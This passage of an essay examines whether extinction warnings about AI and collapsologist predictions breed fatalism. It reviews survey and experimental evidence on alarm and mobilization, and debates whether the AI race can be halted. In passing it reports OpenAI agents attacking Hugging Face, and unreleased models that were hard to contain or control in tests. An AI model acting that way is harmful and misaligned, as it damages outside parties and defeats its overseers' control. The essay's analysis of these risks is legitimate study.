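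The autumn of 2026 would be a good period to study, because the warnings reached far more people than in 2024. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024, the month of the second experiment, drew 6.1 million views, according to Fortune (2026), compared with more than 100 million for Coxon's. However, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Americans were souring on AI over present concerns, namely jobs, power bills and data centres, long before extinction entered the mainstream conversation.

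### Does alarm mobilize people?

Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about signing a petition and supporting AI policies, but their article reports results only for the ratings. Other researchers have studied mobilization more directly.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, take the danger of extinction seriously but advise campaigners to talk about something else. They argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate anything that grows exponentially, and pay little attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction, with three on each. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

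Messages about jobs ranked first, messages about children also did well, and messages about extinction ranked last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This method ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if every message would move people to act. The study had no control group, and the researchers did not check whether people went on to sign or write anything. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also lower a theme's average. A line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real did this to the mental health theme.

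The researchers' focus groups also cast doubt on the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore be compelling and still lead people to the private response that critics of the collapsologists complained about.

Trippenbach and colleagues also note that three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement. Public searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when news broke of suicides linked to chatbots. They wrote this ten months before Coxon resigned, so the figures are worth checking again given the reaction to his posts.

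Their advice to talk about nearer harms refers to harms closer to people's own lives, not necessarily ones that will come sooner. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which the researchers Menon and Zhang told people in March 2024 that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. People told that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those told that it was distant. This result gives little support to forecasters who hope that an early date will rouse the public, at least about jobs.

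The best evidence about political action also concerns jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment conducted in autumn 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most read a statement about AI and automation by an invented politician. An optimistic version promised new jobs, a pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and a balanced version combined the two. A control group read nothing. The researchers then asked participants whether politicians should intervene and offered them a choice of three real petitions on Change.org.

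In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on people's willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic statement lowered that willingness by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5. However, the pessimistic statement ended with a promise to protect workers, so the result is weak evidence about how people respond to warnings that offer no remedy.

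The effect on opinion did not last. When 2,991 of the participants answered again about two months later, the groups no longer differed. Stated intentions also predicted behavior poorly. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. One reason may be that the polling company allowed the link to the petition only at the end of the survey. Even so, the gap is a good reason to discount any study that measures only intentions.

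Alarm can also change what people want from governments without changing what they do themselves. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* describes an experiment with 993 respondents, about half of whom received information that unrestricted AI tools erode students' quantitative skills. Before reading it, people on average thought AI improved those skills, and afterwards they thought it harmed them. Their demand for AI tools hardly changed, but they became more supportive of restrictions for everyone. Parents may fear that acting alone would put their child at a disadvantage. AI companies describe their own situation similarly. However, the danger in this experiment was only to students' quantitative skills, and people might behave differently if they feared for their lives.

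In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied people who had heard the whole argument that building superhuman AI would cause human extinction. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 completed a survey both before and after the event.

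Survey respondents estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject changed most. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's confidence in its answers rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

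This is weak evidence about the effect of the talk. The study had no control group of similar people who answered the questions twice without hearing Soares in between. The audience had chosen to come and was already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to give the speaker the answer he wanted. Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

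The answers do bear on Pinker's question of why anyone would try to reduce a risk if humanity is doomed. After the event, 65% of the 89 people put the risk at 40% or more, and 96% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. Even if everyone who did not agree had a high estimate, at least nine in ten of those with high estimates agreed. These people did not think a high risk made the effort pointless. But it is easy to agree with a survey statement, and Kestin and Soares did not ask what people did in the following weeks.

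### Does fear or hopelessness paralyse people?

The AI studies described so far did not report whether warnings left people feeling hopeless. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM)* comes a little closer by reporting on anxiety. In this experiment, 170 Americans read about either social networks where AI agents talk only to one another or AI that serves people. Those who read about the AI-only networks saw AI as a greater threat to human existence, and the results for anxiety followed a similar pattern. Heavy users of AI accounted for most of the effect. Anxiety differs from hopelessness, however, because anxious people may still be looking for a way out.

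FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) says campaigners can reduce fatalism by explaining clearly that AI differs from human thinking. The institute tested messages on 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, according to its methods supplement, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Because those messages were about bias in AI, the tests can't show whether the same explanation would calm someone who fears extinction, especially since a machine that thinks differently from us could still be dangerous.

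Climate research is the nearest substitute for the missing studies, but an imperfect one, because people can do something about the climate at home and few climate scientists predict that everyone will die.

*Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger and colleagues, 2023) combined 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change, where engagement included seeking information and supporting policies as well as acting. More hopeful people were somewhat more engaged, as we would expect if despair paralyses people. The correlation was 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But it depended heavily on the kind of hope. It was 0.40 for hope about what people could do themselves, and −0.40 for hope based on the belief that climate change is not a problem. People with the second kind of hope tended to be less engaged, which is a problem for anyone who wants to replace alarm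 with reassurance.

A correlation does not show that hope makes people act, since acting may also make people hopeful. When researchers tried to raise hope, engagement increased by an average of only 0.08 standard deviations. At that size, a random person given the hopeful message would be more engaged than a random person from the comparison group about 52% of the time. Messages that society could solve the problem had almost no effect. Messages about what individuals could do had a larger effect, 0.18 standard deviations, but that figure comes from only two comparisons. The larger effect fits Masset's view that people deal with a danger when they believe they can take a useful step.

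In 21 of the 24 experiments, researchers measured engagement immediately after the message, and only one of the 46 studies looked at climate activists. We therefore know little about whether hope keeps people engaged for years, as a campaign needs. The meta-analysis also doesn't cover what matters most here, the effect of telling people that all is lost, which can't be inferred from the effect of adding a little hope.

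Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested both gloomy and encouraging appeals. They assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and work on a tedious task. The task was to pick out certain numbers on a page, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed, up to eight per person.

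The message designed to arouse negative emotions raised willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. None of the eleven interventions increased the number of trees planted, and four seemed to reduce it, including the negative-emotion message.

Paralysis caused by gloom is an unlikely explanation for this pattern. One of the other three messages was an appeal to work together, and another was the letter to a future generation, neither of which tells people that the cause is lost. All four took a long time to complete, so participants may have had less time or patience left for a boring task. When the researchers adjusted for the time people had spent, some of the negative effects remained, while five shorter messages now seemed to increase tree planting. There is firmer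 evidence that a message can make people more willing to press a share button without making them more willing to work.

In 2026, psychologists in Britain published a further analysis of 418 people from the British part of this test. They had asked these people how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment. People who felt more fear supported climate policies more, while people who felt more dread supported them less. The researchers suggest that dread may be a fear so intense that people defend themselves against it by rejecting the message. If so, a speaker could frighten an audience into supporting a policy and then lose that support by frightening them more.

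This analysis offers only weak evidence for that idea, which deserves a proper test. The psychologists compared people who happened to feel fear or dread, possibly about something other than the climate, and asked about emotions after the policy questions. They also tested ten emotions against three outcomes, and one or two of those thirty comparisons would be expected to pass the usual threshold by chance. The ten emotions and gender together explained only about 5% of the differences in policy support. The emotions did not significantly predict how much work people did on the tree-planting task.

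A bleak picture of the future can also strengthen people's intentions. *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All* (Daysh, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 413 and 440 people. Some participants chose images of a future in which people had largely dealt with climate change and wrote about it, while others did the same for a future in which people had not. In both experiments, imagining the good future made people more hopeful, and more hopeful people intended to do more. Imagining the bad future made people more afraid, and more fearful people also intended to do more, but this pattern was clear only in the second experiment.

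Daysh and colleagues assigned the futures at random but not the emotions, so people already inclined to act may also have felt more hope or fear. The study measured intentions, and most of the people who intended to sign Battiston's petitions never did.

### People who think it is already too late

In July 2025, the Canadian environmentalist David Suzuki declared the fight against climate change lost. Ross examined the response in *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* by surveying 1,431 Canadians a few weeks later. About 18% remembered the headline that it was too late, and 54% of those had discussed it with others. Their most common reactions were frustration, helplessness and anxiety. This partly supports the charge that fatalistic statements spread despair, although people who are discussing a problem have not completely withdrawn from it. Ross did not compare them with similar people who had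 missed the headline, and called for research on whether such messages affect what people do.

Only 11 to 12% of Canadians in the survey believed that climate action no longer mattered, but on average respondents guessed that 42% did. Social media may contribute to this overestimate, since as many as 37% of Bluesky users held this belief. Cochet, Servigne and Sinaï argued that people will change their lives only if enough others do. By that reasoning, someone who thinks that four in ten neighbours have given up has less reason to change than someone who knows that about one in nine have. Critics who exaggerate how widespread despair has become may therefore discourage people too.

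Matthew Billet and colleagues came closer to separating pessimism from fatalism. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports on their survey of 1,409 Americans, nearly a third of whom believed that the world would end within their lifetime. Those who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action against them. Those who thought that divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support preventive measures. This fits the idea that fatalism makes people less willing to act and pessimism does not, since humans may be able to stop a catastrophe they are causing but not one that has been divinely ordained. But the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as religion and politics, and Billet's team did not test whether changing people's beliefs would change their responses.

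Billet told DW that people can tolerate distressing threats if they believe that their actions matter and that a utopia will follow. People who fear extinction from AI can't expect a utopia afterwards, so they depend more on believing that their actions matter.

The French figures are harder to interpret. Cassely and Fourquet (2020), in *La France : patrie de la collapsologie ?*, analysed the 2019 IFOP poll in which most French respondents expected civilization to collapse. Half of the well-off agreed, compared with three-quarters of people on modest incomes. Cassely and Fourquet took this as a sign of powerlessness among people with little room to change their situation. They contrasted these people with a small, highly educated minority who frequent online groups about collapse, some of whom have begun to change how they live.

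The poll included no question on what people were doing about the collapse they expected, so it cannot show that the majority was passive. It also cannot show whether people felt powerless before or after they came to expect collapse. People who already feel powerless at work and in politics may find it easier to believe that society will collapse. In that case, the collapsologists' readers would have lost hope before reading them, and urging those readers to be more hopeful would not address the causes.

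### The missing experiment

The evidence is strong enough to reject the claims that reading about extinction reliably makes people care less about present harms and that frightening messages reliably make them less willing to act. But it gives campaigners little reason to rely on alarm, which has mostly changed what people say in the minutes after reading something. The one effect that researchers checked months later had disappeared.

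None of these studies compares a conditional warning with a near-certain one, although much of the quarrel over Yudkowsky's tone is about that difference. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of three texts of equal length. The first would argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but that governments can still stop companies from building it. The second would give the same reasons for fear but conclude that companies will almost certainly build it and everyone will die. The third would be a neutral article about AI. A larger study could also vary the stated probability, say 10% or 95%, separately from whether the text names something the reader can do. If people gave up only when the text named nothing they could do, the high probability would not be what discouraged them.

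The outcome should be political action over the next six months, such as signing a petition, writing to a legislator or going to a meeting. A personal link for each participant would let researchers match signatures to texts, which Battiston and colleagues could not do. Suppose that 3% of the people who read the neutral article go on to act. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%, at the usual 5% threshold, the researchers would need:

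people per group ≈ 7.84 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 5,300

Three groups would require about 16,000 people, 50% more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited but far fewer than took part in the 63-country climate test. The researchers should also measure hopelessness, immediately and again months later, to find out whether the people who stopped acting were the ones who had lost hope.

An experiment like this would raise an ethical problem, because researchers who mislead participants normally tell them the truth afterwards, and doing so on the first day would destroy the effect they want to follow for six months. They could avoid this by using sincere published passages and naming the writers, since there would then be no deception to correct. They would still have to offer help to anyone the passages distressed.

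LeCun's complaint would be right about near-certain warnings if the people who read one did less than those who read the neutral article. If they did more than the neutral group but less than the people who read the conditional warning, the near-certain warning would still help the cause, but the conditional one would help more.

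## Whether the catastrophe can still be stopped, and by whom

It is fair to call people who predict a catastrophe fatalists if they wrongly deny that anyone can do anything about it, or if they overlook something that someone could do. A doctor who truthfully tells a patient that a disease is incurable is not a fatalist, unlike one who wrongly says that nothing will help and so keeps the patient from a treatment. To judge the charge, we have to know what causes the catastrophe and who makes the decisions, and collapse and AI differ greatly on both points.

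### Why collapsologists think it is too late

After watching *Demain*, a hopeful French documentary about ecological "solutions", Pablo Servigne asked people on Facebook whether these would prevent collapse, slow it down or speed it up. Of the 228 who answered, 3.9% said they would prevent it, 41.2% said they would slow it down and 54.8% said they would speed it up. Servigne admits in *Les « solutions » sont nécessaires, mais elles n’empêcheront pas l’effondrement* (2016) that the sample was biased. He did not believe the solutions would prevent collapse either, and he thought the hope of a calm, planned collapse was partly lucid and partly denial.

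His reason is that the world economy is locked into growth. If shoppers boycotted industrial farming, farmers could not simply change their methods, because they depend on oil, heavy machinery, pesticides and long supply chains. The debt system depends on ever more borrowing, so a lasting slowdown would destroy it. On this view, protecting the climate would also bring down the banks.

Damage already done makes matters worse, because the carbon dioxide that people have emitted will keep the planet warmer for centuries and extinct species will not return. Servigne and Stevens add that a disturbance in one system upsets the others in a domino effect that nobody controls, and that only a major shock could now stop growth. Sersiron and Martin, in *Science de l’effondrement ou effondrement de la démarche scientifique?*, remark that this leaves readers to choose between collapse and collapse. They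 also point out that Servigne and Stevens call collapse possible on page 133 of their book and certain on page 136, without giving any proof in between.

Sersiron and Martin, who campaign for climate justice, accept that the world has passed some points of no return, but they deny that the rest is already decided. The UN's climate panel described four possible futures in its fifth report, from strict cuts in emissions to no effort at all. Temperatures rise in all four, but the average rise from the late twentieth-century level by the end of this century ranges from about 1°C in the mildest to 3.7°C in the worst. Politics largely determines which one we get. Servigne and Stevens write that, as a "rule", the most alarming predictions of earlier reports come true. Sersiron and Martin answer that this happened because the people fighting climate change were losing, and that no law of nature requires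 them to keep losing.

Warming is also a matter of degree. Climate scientists estimate that every thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C. At the present rate of about 40 billion tonnes a year, each year of emissions avoided prevents nearly 0.02°C of warming. Thresholds complicate this, since an ice sheet may melt irreversibly once warming passes a certain point. But the thresholds lie at different temperatures, so the world can cross one and still avoid the next.

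People can weaken the links in a chain of failures through banks, power grids and supermarkets, which answers a collapsologist who might reply that such a chain is not a matter of degree. For example, a regulator can require a bank to hold capital worth 10% of its balance sheet instead of 5%. If the bank's assets then lose 6% of their value, it survives, whereas with 5% it would fail.

Servigne prefers the English word "predicament" to "problem", because a predicament has no solution and people can only learn to live with it. One of his examples is type 1 diabetes, but this weakens his case, because insulin can give patients a long life instead of an early death even though it does not cure them. He still hopes to reduce the suffering. But the charge of fatalism is fair against his claim that collapse itself is certain, because he dismisses the political action that the Larrères and others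 propose without showing that it must fail.

### A machine that nobody has built yet

AI risk advocates are better placed to call for prevention, because the system they fear does not yet exist. Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that even the leading companies' unreleased models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

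Far fewer people would also have to agree to stop advanced AI than to stop burning fossil fuels. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, and every government has some say over them. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most advanced AI models. They need enormous numbers of specialized chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced ones. The American government already uses this bottleneck against China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the best China could buy under licence, and that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

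States have held back valuable technologies before. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning among its examples. Biologists who had learned to splice DNA organized a moratorium on their own work, then drew up rules that prohibited certain experiments. Countries barely pursue cloning or genetically modifying people, even without an explicit agreement, and a scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing half a million people a year. That ban looks like a terrible mistake, but it shows how strong restraint can be.

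The list is weaker evidence that AI can be halted than it looks. No country expects human cloning to help it defeat another. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and states limited how many countries had them but did not prevent an arms race.

A partial success is also worth less against AI than against climate change. If nine countries out of ten stop burning coal, the world warms more slowly, but if nine companies out of ten stop work on superintelligence and the tenth builds it, everyone may still die. And the ban has to last. If it had a 5% chance of failing each year, it would have a 64% chance of failing within twenty years (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Grace thinks that people who worry about AI too easily conclude from such figures that a temporary delay is worthless. A ban with these odds would last twenty years on average, and researchers could use the time.

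### The case that nobody can stop the race

Dario Amodei made this case most clearly in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, where he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, or arguably since it learned to control fire. He wrote that if one company did not build it, others would nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He could see no way to persuade those countries to stop.

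He did think a slight slowdown was possible. Democracies could deny their rivals chips, gain a lead of a few years, and use some of it to build AI more carefully. But he noted that American policymakers had largely rejected even this, because AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year.

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that by July about 40% of the value of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI. A government that halted development could therefore wipe out a good part of its voters' savings. The article also notes that freely downloadable models were closing the gap with the best ones. This will make it harder for a few companies or governments to control the technology, and a halt will have to bind more people the longer it takes to arrange.

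Careful developers give a further reason to continue. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Yet he also said that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to remain at the frontier. He thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI built by others.

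In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic makes a more conditional promise. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but thinks stopping alone would only change which developer was ahead. Verification is the obstacle, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that cheated could take the lead. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections when they banned intermediate-range missiles, but Anthropic points out that such arrangements took decades to build.

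Companies face competitive pressure, but they have more freedom than this account suggests. OpenAI paused some of its model development after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If competition keeps a company from being careful on its own, it should welcome rules that also bind its competitors. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), New York legislator Alex Bores complained that OpenAI had instead tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

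### Grace's reply

Grace wrote her essay for people who already feared extinction. As she tells it, they had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence and decided it was too hard, but they dismissed the idea of stopping others from building a bad one because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She thought they were much more ambitious about the first project than the second.

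She attacks the belief that technology follows an inevitable path and that trying to leave it is futile. She doesn't call this belief fatalism, but it fits the definition. She argues that economic forces are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

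She also doubts that AI development is an arms race. In her model of an ordinary one, building weapons costs a country one unit, and a country that builds while its rival does not takes ten units from the rival. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose that building may also destroy both countries, which costs each of them ten units. If *p* is the chance of destruction, a country that builds alone can expect:

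9 × (1 − p) − 11 × p = 9 − 20p

Grace works out the case where *p* is 50%. The same rules give the other rows:

| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | Build, rival refrains | Build, rival builds | Refrain, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +7 | −2 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | −10 |

If both countries refrain from building, each gets a payoff of zero. If the chance of doom is 10%, a country should build whatever its rival does. At 50%, it should do whatever its rival does, so two countries that trust each other can both refrain. At 95%, it should refrain even if its rival builds. People who think doom is nearly certain therefore have the least reason to join the race.

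These payoffs are invented, as Grace says, and they make extinction only ten times as bad as the cost of building. If extinction is a hundred times as bad, building alone is no longer worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 8%, which is below Hubinger's estimate.

In the model, a government that puts the risk at 2% will build, and a rival that puts it at 50% will then do better by building too, which could also keep the race going. To stop them, somebody has to convince both governments that the danger is serious and let each check on the other. Grace later added, in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), that the AI itself may win this race.

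In one version of another of her models, a careful developer races a rival that spends nothing on safety, and unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. The careful developer should still put everything into safety, even though it will then certainly lose the race, because half the benefit of its safety work passes to the rival. The result depends on that assumption of half, and a rival in a hurry might use much less of the work. But it shows that a careful developer may not have to stay ahead to do good.

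### Talks and doubts in late 2026

Amodei changed his mind within eight months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that risk prevention had time to catch up, though he still expected progress to seem fast (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. The July appeal by industry employees had been more cautious and did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

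The American government was less willing to pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned. Stubbs (2026), a French magazine article in *Y a-t-il un pilote dans l'IA?*, explained the lack of regulation the same way.

Grace pointed out in 2022 that if fear of China was all that kept America from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down together. Sixteen days after Bessent's remark, President Xi Jinping came to the White House and urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). This counts against the idea that China was the only obstacle. But urging safeguards is easy, and Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) describes China's account of the talks, in which Xi spoke of continuing a dialogue and preventing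 misuse. That falls well short of offering to halt. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails". They discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work.

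Even a binding treaty on these lines would not meet the advocates' demand, because it would restrict how armies use AI, and a company could build a superintelligence without breaking it. Three days before the meeting, Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Bessent also insisted that American companies had to keep their lead. Still, the talks show that the two governments can discuss AI while competing. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

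Five days after Shenzhen, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. The sources were anonymous, and we cannot tell from the report what share of the staff agrees with them.

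One proposal was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. That would protect the public from some misuse, but it would not stop the race, because a company could still use a secret model to build the next one. It would also make it harder for outsiders to see what the companies were doing. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases.

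Staff who want training to stop have some power. Grace suggested that researchers who think their work could kill everyone should organize and refuse together to do it. But that power is shrinking, because a refusal does less damage to a company that needs fewer researchers. By June, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

### Who is the fatalist?

Yudkowsky and Soares campaign to stop anyone from building a superintelligence because they think nobody can make one safe with present techniques. In January, Amodei thought nobody could stop others from building one, so he worked on making it safe. Each side looks fatalistic to the other, but neither was fatalistic about extinction, because both were trying to lower the risk.

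Someone who gave up on both would be a fatalist. Yudkowsky came closest in his "death with dignity" post of April 2022, but even then he wanted people to improve the odds of survival. Once MIRI began to campaign for a worldwide halt, the charge of fatalism no longer fitted him, however likely he thought catastrophe was.

The charge of fatalism better fits those who say that nobody can stop the race. They may be right. Congress has not passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and no treaty limits the training of AI. But they are predicting what a few governments and companies will choose, and Amodei's change of mind shows how quickly such choices can change. They overlook this if they treat others' refusal to stop as fixed without making a serious offer to stop together.

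The effect of a fatalistic claim also depends on who makes it. Servigne has no control over oil production, so his belief that collapse is certain has little effect on how much oil the world burns. But Bessent belongs to one of the two governments whose consent a halt would need most. When he says that America cannot pause because China won't, he gives Chinese officials a reason to say the same about America.
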